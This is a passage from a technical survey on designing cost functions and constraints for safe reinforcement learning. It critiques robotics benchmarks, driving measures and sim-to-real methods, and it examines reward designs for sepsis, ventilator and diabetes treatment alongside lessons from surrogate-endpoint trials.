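Counting steps also fails to distinguish one long violation from many short ones. A robot that stays in one hazard for 25 steps has the same cost as a robot that enters 25 hazards for one step each. If the harm happens on entry, as when a wheel runs over a foot, the second robot is far worse. Ray and colleagues are therefore only partly right to argue that a lower cost per step corresponds directly to safety because it means that fewer unsafe things happened.

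### When a policy counts as "safe"

Researchers often divide the cost by the limit so that they can compare results across tasks. Ji and colleagues report this normalised cost and treat values above 1 as breaking the limit. Offline benchmarks, in which the policy learns only from recorded data, use the same convention with lower limits. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, use a limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 for tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive. They call a policy safe if its average normalised cost is 1 or less.

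A policy with a cost of 20 on a Safety-Gymnasium task has a normalised cost of 0.8 under the original limit and 2 under the offline one. The same behaviour would therefore count as "safe" in one paper and "unsafe" in another. To find the robot's average cost per step, a reader has to multiply the normalised cost by the limit and divide by the episode length.

The average can also hide a bad result. In one task, where a car drives to a goal past hazards and vases, Keswani and colleagues report a normalised cost of 0.65 for their own method, with a standard deviation of 1.10 over three training runs. Costs can't be negative, and three non-negative numbers can have that mean and spread only if one of them is about 1.9. So one policy incurred nearly twice the permitted cost, yet the method counts as safe on this task because its mean is below the limit. Someone training a policy for a real machine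 will install only one, which may be the bad one.

A robot may also have a low cost, and so count as safe, because it does hardly anything. On a hard Safety-Gymnasium task for a four-legged robot, an algorithm that ignores costs had a return of about 42 and a cost of 123. PPO-Lagrangian, the best-known Lagrangian method, reduced the cost to 0 and the return to 0.06. On the hardest version of the raised-feet task in CRAX, five methods stayed within the cost limit, but four of them had a return of 0.0 and the fifth had 0.1.

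On the easiest versions of two CRAX tasks, the algorithm that ignores costs ended with average costs of 15 and 20, already under the limit of 25. Any reasonable method will look safe on these versions, so they are a poor test of how well a method enforces a constraint.

### Why the benchmarks are good at comparing algorithms

Most of these oddities matter less when choosing an algorithm. Every algorithm faces the same limit, so it hardly matters that nobody derived 25 from an injury rate. The limit does need to be hard enough to separate good algorithms from bad ones, and on many tasks it is. In CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, but it had the highest return among the safe methods in only two. P3O had the highest return among the safe methods in eight and stayed within the limit in 71%. A designer who cares most about the constraint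 would start with PPO-Lagrangian, and one who can tolerate some violations might try P3O.

Simulators also make the cost easy to calculate. The program stores the position of every object, so it can check at each step whether the robot is inside a circle or touching a vase, and it never misses a violation or reports a false one. Safety Gym also calculates the robot's distance readings from these stored positions and gives the robot a separate sensor for each kind of object, so the robot never has to distinguish a vase from a gremlin.

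Violations in a simulator also do no physical damage. Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for 10 million steps, so a run that kept to the permitted rate throughout would still include 250,000 unsafe steps. They point out that standard methods without a memory of past experience must keep encountering danger to learn about it. In a simulator this uses a little electricity, and the program moves the robot and all the objects to fresh positions after each episode.

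Because simulations run quickly, researchers can repeat an experiment often enough to trust the result. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method 20 times on the easiest tasks and measured how uncertain the average score was. The margin of error was about 90% of the score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank slowly after that. This casts some doubt on older comparisons, including those in Safety Gym, which used three runs per task. Tomilin and colleagues ran the full set of CRAX experiments in two weeks on one graphics processor, and they estimate that it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

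### What changes on a physical machine

On a physical machine, the cost has to come from sensors. The warehouse cart's sensor can miss a crouching person or mistake a hanging strip of plastic for one. In the second case, the cost function counts a close pass that never happened, and the cart learns to avoid a harmless doorway. A simulator can imitate such errors in what the policy observes, but it normally calculates the cost from the true positions, so these errors don't distort the constraint.

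CRAX gives some idea of how much exact readings help. In one set of experiments, the policy received small camera images instead. Every method earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the cost limit, and on five of the eight tasks no method learned anything useful. The simulator still supplied a correct cost at every step. A real robot with a camera has to use the same kind of image both to choose its actions and to judge whether it has just done something unsafe.

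A physical robot also doesn't reset after each episode. A broken vase stays broken, a damaged gripper may change how the robot moves for the rest of the day, and someone has to lift a fallen robot back onto its feet. People can't gather 250,000 examples of a robot hitting a person, so they have to base the cost on existing knowledge of what injures people.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to complex real applications and that they have not fully covered constraints involving people who work alongside a machine. Engineers have already written down many of those constraints for industrial robots.

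### Contact between robots and people

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work next to people without a fence, sets limits on force and pressure for 29 points on the body. A robot that traps part of a person may press with at most 140 newtons on the chest, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram load, and 65 newtons on the face. For a brief impact from which the person can recoil, the chest limit doubles to 280 newtons. The pressure limit at the breastbone is 120 newtons per square centimetre. The pressure limits come from tests in which volunteers indicated when pressure began to hurt, so they are meant to prevent pain as well as injury. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated these requirements, which gives them more weight than they had as a separate document.

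A binary contact cost ranks contacts quite differently. Suppose that a robot arm touches a worker's chest in one of three ways:

| Contact | Total binary cost | Compared with the limits |
|---|---|---|
| The arm leans on the worker with 40 N for 20 steps | 20 | Well within the force limit of 140 N |
| A sharp corner of 0.25 cm² presses on the breastbone with 60 N for 5 steps | 5 | Force is within the limit, but the pressure of 240 N/cm² is twice what is allowed |
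| The arm strikes the worker with 500 N for one step | 1 | Far over the impact limit of 280 N |

The binary cost ranks the three episodes in exactly the wrong order, so training would discourage the gentle push long before it discouraged the blow. With a cost limit of 25, all three episodes also count as safe.

A better cost would measure by how much a contact exceeds the limits:

$$c_t = \max\!\Big(0,\;\; \frac{F_t}{F_{\max}} - 1,\;\; \frac{p_t}{p_{\max}} - 1\Big)$$

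where F and p are the force and pressure at step t, and the limits depend on the body part and on whether the contact is brief or sustained. The gentle push now costs nothing, the sharp corner costs 1 per step and the blow costs about 0.8. Adding up these costs and limiting the average would still be wrong, because the limits in the standard apply to every single contact. A constraint on the peak fits better than one on the sum.

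This cost is harder to calculate than a binary one because it depends on which part of the body the robot touched, how large the contact area was and how hard the robot pressed. Few robots can measure all three while they work. Engineers therefore test an installation beforehand by having the robot strike or squeeze a measuring device that gives way roughly as a body would. They then limit the robot's speed and force so that the worst foreseeable contact stays within the limits. For a learned policy, this suggests training with a cost that is easier to calculate, such as a hinge on speed near people, enforcing the speed limit with a separate controller, and testing the robot with the measuring device.

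### Collisions and near misses in driving

Driving simulators often assign a fixed cost to a collision or to leaving the road. This has the same weakness as the binary contact cost. Bumping a bollard at 1 m/s and hitting a pedestrian at 15 m/s both have a cost of 1, though the car has 225 times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed. A collision cost also stays at zero until the collision happens, when someone may already be hurt.

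Traffic engineers often use time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres behind one travelling at 10 m/s, has a time to collision of 3 seconds. A hinge cost can start to grow when this time falls below a threshold such as 2 seconds, so the policy is penalized well before a crash. Near misses are also much more common than crashes, so they provide more examples to learn from.

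Time to collision also misses the danger of following too closely. A car that follows another at the same speed never closes the distance, so its time to collision is infinite even if it is 5 metres behind on a motorway. At 25 m/s, it would cover those 5 metres in a fifth of a second if the car in front hit something and stopped instantly. A policy trained on time to collision alone could therefore learn to tailgate. Adding a minimum following time fixes this case, but both measures still poorly reflect the risk of hitting a child who is about to step off the pavement.

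Neither measure tracks how many people get hurt, so companies and regulators count crashes per million miles and sort them by severity. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes separate rates for crashes with any reported injury, with an inflated airbag, and with serious injuries. These rates are close to what people care about, but such crashes are too rare to train on. In the United States, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. A sensible approach is to train on near misses, judge the car by injuries, and check whether cars with fewer near misses injure fewer people.

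### Moving a constraint from simulation to hardware

Most teams want to train in simulation and then move the policy to a physical machine. A policy that barely meets the cost limit in the simulator may exceed it on the machine if the floor is more slippery or the motors respond more slowly.

Results can differ even between two simulators. Tomilin and colleagues trained the Ant robot in CRAX and in Safety-Gymnasium with the same type of algorithm and the same speed limit. Both runs ended with a return of about 3,000 and a cost that hovered around the limit of 25, but the CRAX run took about half as many steps and exceeded the cost limit by less during training. The two packages calculate contact with the ground differently, and their training programs also differ. The similar final results are encouraging, but a policy whose cost hovers around the limit has no safety margin if a real floor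 behaves differently from both simulations.

A common remedy is domain randomisation, which means training in many versions of the simulator with different friction, weights and delays. This makes a policy more robust, but it averages the cost over the versions, so a policy can stay within the limit on average and still break it in the version that resembles the real machine.

*SPiDR* (2025), a method for moving policies safely from simulators to robots, deals with this by changing the cost. At each step, it compares what several versions of the simulator predict will happen next and adds a charge for their disagreement. In simplified form:

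$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \eta\, u(s,a)$$

where c is the original cost, u measures how far the predictions differ and η sets the size of the charge. The policy then has to keep the total of this higher cost under the original limit.

Suppose the warehouse cart brakes in several versions of its simulator, each with a different friction. The predicted positions after braking differ by 2 centimetres at walking pace and by 80 centimetres at full speed. With η at 0.5 per metre, braking adds 0.01 to the cost at walking pace and 0.4 at full speed. The cart learns to slow down only where the outcome of braking is uncertain. This is more precise than lowering the cost limit, which would make the cart more cautious everywhere.

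The method comes with a proof that the policy will satisfy the constraint on the real machine if the added penalty is large enough to cover the difference between simulator and reality. In experiments, policies kept to their constraints and still performed well when moved between simulators and then onto two physical robots, a small race car and a four-legged walker. The robot tests are better evidence than another simulated benchmark, but both robots are small research machines.

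The condition in the proof is hard to meet. If every version of the simulator models a dry floor, their predictions about braking on a wet floor will be similar but wrong, so the added penalty will be close to zero just where it is needed. The method also relies on the original cost being correct. It can make the cart more careful about close passes, but it can't detect that one metre was the wrong distance.

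### A cooling system with limits set by its operators

Some industrial machines avoid many of these problems. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that DeepMind and Google used to cool data centres. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how various settings would affect energy use, and chose the settings that would save the most energy while satisfying a set of safety constraints. The data centre's own control system then checked the settings again before applying them. Operators could take over at any time, and they deliberately limited the system to a narrower range than the equipment could handle. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

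The reward and the constraint were easy to choose here. Energy use can be metered and priced. The main danger is that the computers overheat, which can be checked directly with a thermometer. The operators already knew what temperatures their equipment tolerates, whereas a doctor can seldom state a patient's safe limits so simply. Temperatures also change slowly enough for a person or a simpler controller to step in.

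The narrower range reduced the savings but added a margin of safety. CRAX suggests that such a margin can greatly reduce performance at first. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the cost limit from 25 to 15, PPO-Lagrangian lost much more return than it gained when they raised the limit to 35. Operators who start with tight limits should therefore expect a new controller to perform disappointingly. They can loosen the limits in small steps as they gather records of its behavior, comparing the extra savings with the measured temperatures after each step.

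## Costs and rewards for medical treatment

Intensive-care doctors have dozens of readings for each patient, but none shows harm as directly as a thermometer shows overheating in a data centre. Researchers have instead used survival, organ-failure scores and whether readings stay within healthy ranges. Most of the work here concerns sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail), ventilator settings or insulin for diabetes.

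### Why costs from robotics don't carry over

No sensor detects harm to a patient the way Safety Gym detects contact with a vase. If blood pressure falls an hour after a dose change, the cause may be the drug, an infection or a faulty line, and the monitor shows the same number in each case. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, note that constrained methods usually assume a directly observable cost. They argue that such a cost is hard to obtain in healthcare because patients differ and treatment has several aims at once.

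Outcomes are also delayed. A robot incurs the cost of a collision in the step when it collides. Sepsis researchers often divide treatment into four-hour steps, so the first three days contain 18 decisions, and the patient may die weeks after the last of them. If one better decision raised the chance of survival from 80% to 80.5%, even a randomised trial would need about 100,000 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably.

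When the outcomes do arrive, they partly reflect how ill the patients were to begin with. Fang and colleagues cite a 90% mortality rate for vasopressor doses above 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min). Doctors give such doses to patients who are already close to death, so the figure doesn't show what the dose did. In this invented example, the high dose lowers mortality among mildly and severely ill patients alike:

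| Patients | Deaths at the low dose | Deaths at the high dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 90 of 900 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Severely ill | 60 of 100 (60%) | 450 of 900 (50%) |
| All | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 455 of 1,000 (45.5%) |

A cost based on the bottom row would make the high dose look three times as dangerous as the low one, and the policy would learn to withhold a drug that helps. Comparing patients of equal severity solves the problem here because the table records severity, but doctors also act on things that nobody records, such as how a patient looks.

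A safe dose varies from patient to patient and depends on what the patient has already received, unlike a hazard circle in Safety Gym, which has the same radius for every robot. A vasopressor dose of 0.5 µg/kg/min may be right for someone whose dose has climbed steadily since morning but dangerous for someone who was on 0.05 four hours ago. Fang and colleagues found that doctors gave different doses to patients in the same recorded state, and attributed this to the patients' histories. A cost that depends only on the current state and action can't account for earlier doses unless the designer adds them to the state. Hidden differences between patients are harder to handle. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, contrast a robot's size, which engineers can observe, with the hidden metabolic traits that make patients respond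 differently to insulin.

Harm from inaction also matters more in medicine than in most robot benchmarks. A patient in septic shock, whose blood pressure is dangerously low, can die without treatment, so the cost metric has to rise when the policy treats too little as well as when it treats too much.

A policy must not learn by trial and error on patients, so it usually has to learn offline from hospital records. These records mostly contain doses that doctors thought reasonable, so they provide little evidence about what cost to assign to other doses.

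### Survival and organ failure in sepsis

The most direct reward is survival. *The artificial intelligence clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) trained a policy with a reward of +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. This reward measures what people care about, but it does not indicate which of the many decisions mattered.

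Many researchers therefore use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds the ratings. Higher totals are worse. For sepsis, Fang and colleagues use this reward, which they take from earlier work:

$$r_t = -0.25\,\tanh(S_t - 6)\; -\; 0.2\,(S_{t+1} - S_t)$$

where S is the SOFA score at each four-hour step. The first term depends on the current score. They chose 6 as the cut-off because mortality rises sharply above it. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so this term always stays between −0.25 and 0.25. The second term penalises a rising score and rewards a falling one.

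If the score rises from 8 to 10, the reward is −0.25 × tanh(2) − 0.2 × 2, or about −0.64. Other cases show how the two terms interact:

| SOFA now | SOFA at the next step | Term for the current score | Term for the change | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | −0.24 | −0.40 | −0.64 |
| 8 | 8 | −0.24 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 8 | 6 | −0.24 | +0.40 | +0.16 |
| 14 | 14 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | +0.24 | 0 | +0.24 |

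The policy gets feedback every four hours, which makes learning much easier. But the reward for staying at a severity score of 14 is hardly lower than the reward for staying at 8, although a patient at 14 is far more likely to die.

A worse problem is that the printed formula has no term for death. A patient who stays at a score of 14 for three days and survives has a total reward of about −4.5. One who dies after a day at that score has a total of only −1.5 because the penalties stop, so the early death scores higher. Adding a final reward for the outcome fixes this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) used +15 for survival and −15 for death, which would change the two totals to 10.5 and −16.5.

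SOFA also counts part of the treatment as illness. In the original version of the score, low average blood pressure adds 1 point, but norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, adds 3 points at doses up to 0.1 µg/kg/min and 4 points above that. If a doctor starts a patient with low blood pressure on 0.2 µg/kg/min, the score rises by 3 and the reward falls by 0.6 at the step when treatment begins. The policy gets the 0.6 back if the drug is later stopped and blood pressure is still low, but until then the penalty favors delaying a drug that the patient may need. Designers can avoid this by leaving the vasopressor points out of the score and using measured blood pressure and signs of blood flow instead.

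### When to start vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), published in JAMA, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower decision of when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already on norepinephrine. They used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. According to a 2025 summary of the same title from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM), the training group was 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. The other patients were used for validation.

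According to ICU Management & Practice (2025), training aimed to maximise survival and haemodynamic stability (steady blood pressure and circulation). Stability gives quicker feedback than survival. However, vasopressin is given to raise blood pressure, so a reward for stability may favour starting it early whether or not that saves lives.

In a summary for JournalFeed, Lesnick reports that the model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. The model recommended starting it at a median of 4 hours after the onset of shock and a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min, while doctors started it at 5 hours and 0.37 µg/kg/min. Patients whose treatment matched the model's advice had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, this odds ratio corresponds to a death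 rate of about 35%.

The advice may not have caused this large benefit. Nobody assigned patients to treatment that followed the model, and those whose doctors happened to agree with it may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to help clinicians interpret AI studies, calls the benefit larger than expected and advises caution. It cites randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs in which the relative risk of death was 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The fall from 40% to 35% is a relative risk of about 0.88, which lies just inside that interval, so the trials don't rule out the OVISS estimate. They also mostly tested whether to give these drugs, while OVISS is about whom to treat and when.

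Analyses of other records conflict on timing. ICU Management & Practice describes one in which starting within six hours was associated with lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.69). The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* discusses another study of large databases and concludes that the severity of shock affects outcomes more than any time cut-off.

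A randomised trial can separate the effect of timing from that of severity. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes one, called VASSPR, in which whole hospitals switch between two strategies. Doctors add vasopressin when the other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine under one strategy, and 0.4 under the other. The trial tests whether starting vasopressin earlier, as the model tends to recommend, helps patients, but it doesn't test the model itself.

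### Rewards for ventilator settings

A ventilator keeps a patient alive but can injure the lungs, and long use weakens the breathing muscles. Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on the first 72 hours of ventilation. The final reward is +1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −1 otherwise. At each earlier step, the reward depends on the change in APACHE II, a severity score in which higher numbers mean a sicker patient:

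$$r_t = \frac{A_{t+1} - A_t}{A_{\max} - A_{\min}}$$

This formula has the wrong sign for its stated purpose of encouraging improvement. The numerator should be A_t − A_{t+1}. The nine variables they kept can add up to 44 points, leaving aside the extra points for acute kidney failure, so a patient whose score worsens from 15 to 20 produces a reward of 5/44, or about +0.11, and an improvement from 20 to 15 produces −0.11. Fang and colleagues, who call their method the Constraint Transformer, print the same formula for their own ventilation experiments. The training code may have used the correct sign, since a minus sign is easily lost in a write-up.

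The sign would matter a lot in training because Kondrup and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.75 per four-hour step. At the first of the 18 steps, the final reward is discounted to 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.0075, of its value. The difference between survival and death is then worth 0.015, less than the 0.023 for a one-point change in the APACHE II score during the first four hours. Early in treatment, such a policy mostly follows APACHE II, although its stated aim is survival at 90 days, so with the wrong sign it would learn to make patients sicker.

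The results suggest that the policy trained with the intermediate reward did not learn to worsen patients' APACHE II scores. Kondrup and colleagues used off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's performance from records of other people's decisions, and rated policies by survival alone. The estimates were 0.743 for the policy trained with the intermediate reward, 0.729 for one trained without it and 0.502 for doctors. A policy that had learned to worsen APACHE II would probably have rated below the one that ignored it. Still, the gain from the intermediate reward is small, and such estimates are weak evidence about real patients.

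Kondrup and colleagues were right to remove two quantities from APACHE II: the share of oxygen in the air supplied to the patient and the breathing rate. The policy sets the oxygen level itself, so if the score gave credit for a normal setting, the policy could improve the score by turning the oxygen down, even for a patient who needed more. The vasopressor points in SOFA cause a similar problem.

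Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, argue that mortality is a poor measure of ventilation because it depends so much on the underlying disease. With clinicians, they designed a reward with three parts, given every hour:

$$r_t = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[p_i \text{ in its safe range}]}{\sum_i w_i}\; -\; 1\; +\; w\,\frac{\text{VFD}}{\Delta t_{\max}}$$

The first part is the weighted share of seven measurements that are in their safe ranges. For example, blood pH should be between 7.3 and 7.45, and oxygen saturation between 88% and 96%. Oxygen saturation has an upper limit because too much oxygen can also be harmful. Average blood pressure and heart rate have a weight of 1 each and the other five measurements have a weight of 2 each, for a total of 12. If only pH and blood pressure are out of range, the first part is 9/12, or 0.75. The −1 is a time penalty that discourages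 the policy from keeping a patient on the ventilator to collect more rewards.

VFD stands for ventilator-free days, usually counted over 28 or 30 days. Over 30 days, a patient who comes off the ventilator after 8 days and survives has 22 ventilator-free days. One who comes off at the same point but dies on day 12 has 4, and one who dies on the ventilator has none. The measure reflects mortality and is also higher when survivors come off the ventilator sooner.

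Yousuf and colleagues compared this reward with a mortality reward of ±100 by correlating the values the policy learned for each episode with the patients' measurements. With ventilator-free days, the correlation with the safe-range score was 0.37. With mortality and the same safe ranges, it was 0.04, because the large final reward outweighed the hourly one. Both versions gave lower values to longer episodes, with correlations of −0.33. These results are evidence that the policy learned both parts of the new reward, but they don't show that patients would do better. The data came from 12,572 past patients, and Yousuf and colleagues call for trials.

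Their reward can also favour keeping a patient on the ventilator for longer. They add the ventilator-free part every hour, and they argue that this doesn't favour long episodes because the amount shrinks towards zero as ventilation approaches the maximum. But for a survivor whose measurements all stay in range, the first two parts cancel. With their discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum of 30 days, three days of ventilation then yield a total reward of about 46 times the weight w, while eight days yield about 63 times w.

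Few patients are in range all the time, and each hour out of range makes a longer stay less rewarding. This may be why the learned values still fell as stays got longer. But the patients who remain in range are often those ready to come off treatment. A designer could fix this by dividing the reward by the number of hours, so that a longer stay never increases the undiscounted total.

### Glucose measures for diabetes

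Diabetes is the medical problem most like a robot benchmark because wearable sensors measure glucose every few minutes, validated simulators exist, and doctors have agreed on numerical targets. The main measure is time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It is easy to explain, but it doesn't distinguish a slightly high reading from a dangerously low one. A patient who spends 20% of the day at 190 mg/dL and the rest in range has the same time in range as one who spends that 20% at 45 mg/dL, which can cause loss of consciousness.

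An international panel therefore set separate limits on low glucose. Its report, *Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation* (Battelino, Danne and colleagues, 2019), recommends that most adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes spend more than 70% of the time in range, less than 4% (about 58 minutes a day) below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% (about 14 minutes) below 54. For older and high-risk patients, the limit on time below 70 is 1%. A designer can use these figures directly as constraints, with a binary cost for each reading below 70 and another for each reading below 54. With a reading every five minutes, the limits for most adults allow about 11 readings a day below 70 and 2 below 54.

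The risk index measures how far a reading is from safety. Kwon and colleagues give the formula as

$$r(G) = 10\,f(G)^2, \qquad f(G) = 1.509\,\big[(\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\big]$$

where G is glucose in mg/dL, and they report the average over all readings. The logarithm stretches the low end of the scale, where a few units matter more:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Risk |
|---|---|
| 40 | 36 |
| 54 | 18 |
| 70 | 8 |
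| 112 | 0 |
| 180 | 8 |
| 250 | 22 |
| 310 | 36 |

A reading 30 units below the normal range is therefore as risky as one 130 units above it. But fifteen minutes at 40 in an otherwise perfect day adds less than 0.4 to the day's average risk, so it makes sense to keep the separate limit on time below 54.

For training, Kwon and colleagues use a more detailed cost. It has hinges that start at 70 and 180 and squared terms that start at 54 and 250, so it rises faster when glucose becomes severely low or high. It also penalises glucose that is rising quickly above 160 or falling quickly at any level. This is sensible because the risk at a reading of 80 depends on whether glucose is falling, but the weights are hard to get right. A steady reading of 60 has a cost of about 0.5 per step, while a reading of 200 with a rate of change of 5 in the formula's units has a cost of about 1.2, even though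 the low reading is the more urgent danger.

One reward design handles delayed effects by forecasting. At each step, a simple model predicts glucose over the next two hours with and without the proposed insulin or meal. The policy receives the difference in predicted risk as reward, so it gets credit for preventing high glucose that would have come an hour later. A separate penalty applies when glucose is above 180 and the policy does nothing. It subtracts 0.005 points for each unit above 180, or 0.6 per step at a glucose of 300. Any action avoids this penalty, even a token dose of insulin, so the forecast-based reward has to give more credit to doses that work.

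These measures also let Kwon and colleagues judge the trained policies by something other than the training cost, including on simulated patients that were not used in training.

### Costs built from clinical hazards

Another approach starts from specific mistakes that doctors would consider dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) looks at sudden changes in vasopressor dose. Doctors normally change the dose gradually, because a large jump can make blood pressure swing dangerously. Some earlier policies used only the patient's current state, so they could not account for how far a new dose was from the last one. Jia and colleagues reproduced such a policy, checked it for sudden changes, and modified the training to discourage them.

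The problem persisted in later work. When Fang and colleagues tested a policy trained with a standard algorithm, 21% of its recommendations changed the dose by more than 0.75 µg/kg/min from one step to the next, compared with 2.45% for doctors. Fang and colleagues responded by inferring a cost from doctors' decisions instead of writing a rule about such changes.

Doctors might object to a rule against large changes in treatment because they sometimes make such changes themselves, perhaps when a patient is collapsing. A constraint can allow a few of these changes, whereas a fixed rule would block them all.

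Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied a more systematic method to Komorowski and colleagues' sepsis policy. They used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazards, which were giving too little fluid, too much fluid, too little vasopressor and too much vasopressor. They then turned each hazard into a scenario that a program could detect in patient records, such as a patient with very low blood pressure who gets no vasopressor. In three of the four scenarios, the existing policy recommended fewer hazardous actions than doctors had taken, and in the fourth the difference was not statistically significant. Retraining the policy with penalties for these scenarios in the reward made it safer by this measure, without lowering its estimated performance.

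The comparison with doctors needs some caution because the data may omit the reasons for a doctor's decision. A doctor may withhold a vasopressor because the patient has declined further treatment, or because a blood pressure reading is plainly wrong. Festor and colleagues selected their data to reduce this problem but acknowledge that missing context may explain some of the apparently hazardous decisions.

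Their scenarios have a clear advantage over a cap on doses because they also count withholding a drug as a hazard. Researchers from the same group later studied whether people catch a policy's mistakes. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tested 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward. The doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they paid no more attention to the explanations meant to help them spot the danger.

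### What medical trials show about proxies

Medical researchers faced the problem of misleading proxies long before anyone applied reinforcement learning to patients. They call a measurement that replaces the outcome in a trial a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, set out strict conditions for a valid one. The treatment has to affect the surrogate, the surrogate has to predict the outcome, and the surrogate has to capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. With T for the outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment, the last condition is

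$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

Once you know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't change the estimated chance of survival. This condition fails if the treatment affects survival other than through the surrogate.

The best-known failure is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors had been prescribing drugs to suppress these beats. The trial gave patients a drug, kept only those whose extra beats it suppressed, and randomly assigned them to continue on a drug or take a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but also caused fatal heart rhythm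 disturbances. A policy rewarded for each hour without extra beats would have learned to prescribe these drugs.

ACCORD (2008) tested a less obvious proxy, HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. High HbA1c predicts heart disease and death in people with diabetes. The trial assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to aim for an HbA1c below 6% or the usual 7 to 7.9%. The intensive group reached a median of 6.4%, compared with 7.5% in the standard group, but more of its patients died. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment early, after an average of 3.5 years. Later analyses didn't establish what caused the extra deaths, so a designer could not simply have added a cost for it.

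In 2001, a trial at a single Belgian hospital found that tight control of blood glucose in intensive care saved lives, and many hospitals adopted it. NICE-SUGAR (2009) randomly assigned 6,104 intensive care patients to a glucose target of 81 to 108 mg/dL or to a target of 180 or less. More patients in the tightly controlled group died within 90 days, and 6.8% of that group had severely low blood glucose at least once, compared with 0.5% of the other group.

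| Trial | Proxy that the treatment improved | Deaths with that treatment | Deaths in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Extra heartbeats | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |
| ACCORD | HbA1c | 257 of 5,128 (5.0%) | 203 of 5,123 (4.0%) |
| NICE-SUGAR | Average glucose | 829 of 3,010 (27.5%) | 751 of 3,012 (24.9%) |

NICE-SUGAR also casts doubt on using outpatient glucose measures in intensive care. Average glucose was about 115 mg/dL in the tightly controlled group and 144 in the other, both well within the range of 70 to 180. The risk index is close to 0 at 115 and about 2 at 144, so at these averages the index is lower, and so better, for the treatment with more deaths. Counting severe lows separately would have given some warning.

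A proxy needs stronger validation in reinforcement learning than in a drug trial. Researchers can check a surrogate for one drug at one dose, but a policy chooses among many doses and sequences of doses, and training favors those that improve the proxy most. Some of these may improve the proxy but leave survival unchanged or shorten it. To justify rewarding a policy for lowering the SOFA score, the designer therefore needs evidence that the treatments available to the policy both lower the score and save lives, not just that patients with lower scores live longer.

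When trials have tested a target directly, the designer can use their results. In intensive care, NICE-SUGAR supports keeping glucose below 180 mg/dL, setting a strict limit on low glucose, and giving no extra reward for lowering it from 144 to 115.

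## How to add up the cost and set its limit

A cost function gives one number per step, and a day of glucose readings contains 288 steps. The designer has to decide how to combine these numbers into one figure and what limit to set on it. Most papers limit the average total, which works for some harms but is a very poor measure of others.

### Six ways to write the constraint

Let c_t be the cost at step t of an episode, T the number of steps and C the total cost. The main options are:

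$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Expected sum:} &\quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d \\
\text{Average rate:} &\quad \mathbb{E}[C]\,/\,\mathbb{E}[T] \le d \\
\text{Chance of any violation:} &\quad \Pr(c_t > 0 \text{ for some } t) \le d \\
\text{Conditional value at risk:} &\quad \mathbb{E}[\,C \text{ in the worst share } \alpha \text{ of episodes}\,] \le d \\
\text{Expected peak:} &\quad \mathbb{E}[\max_t c_t] \le d \\
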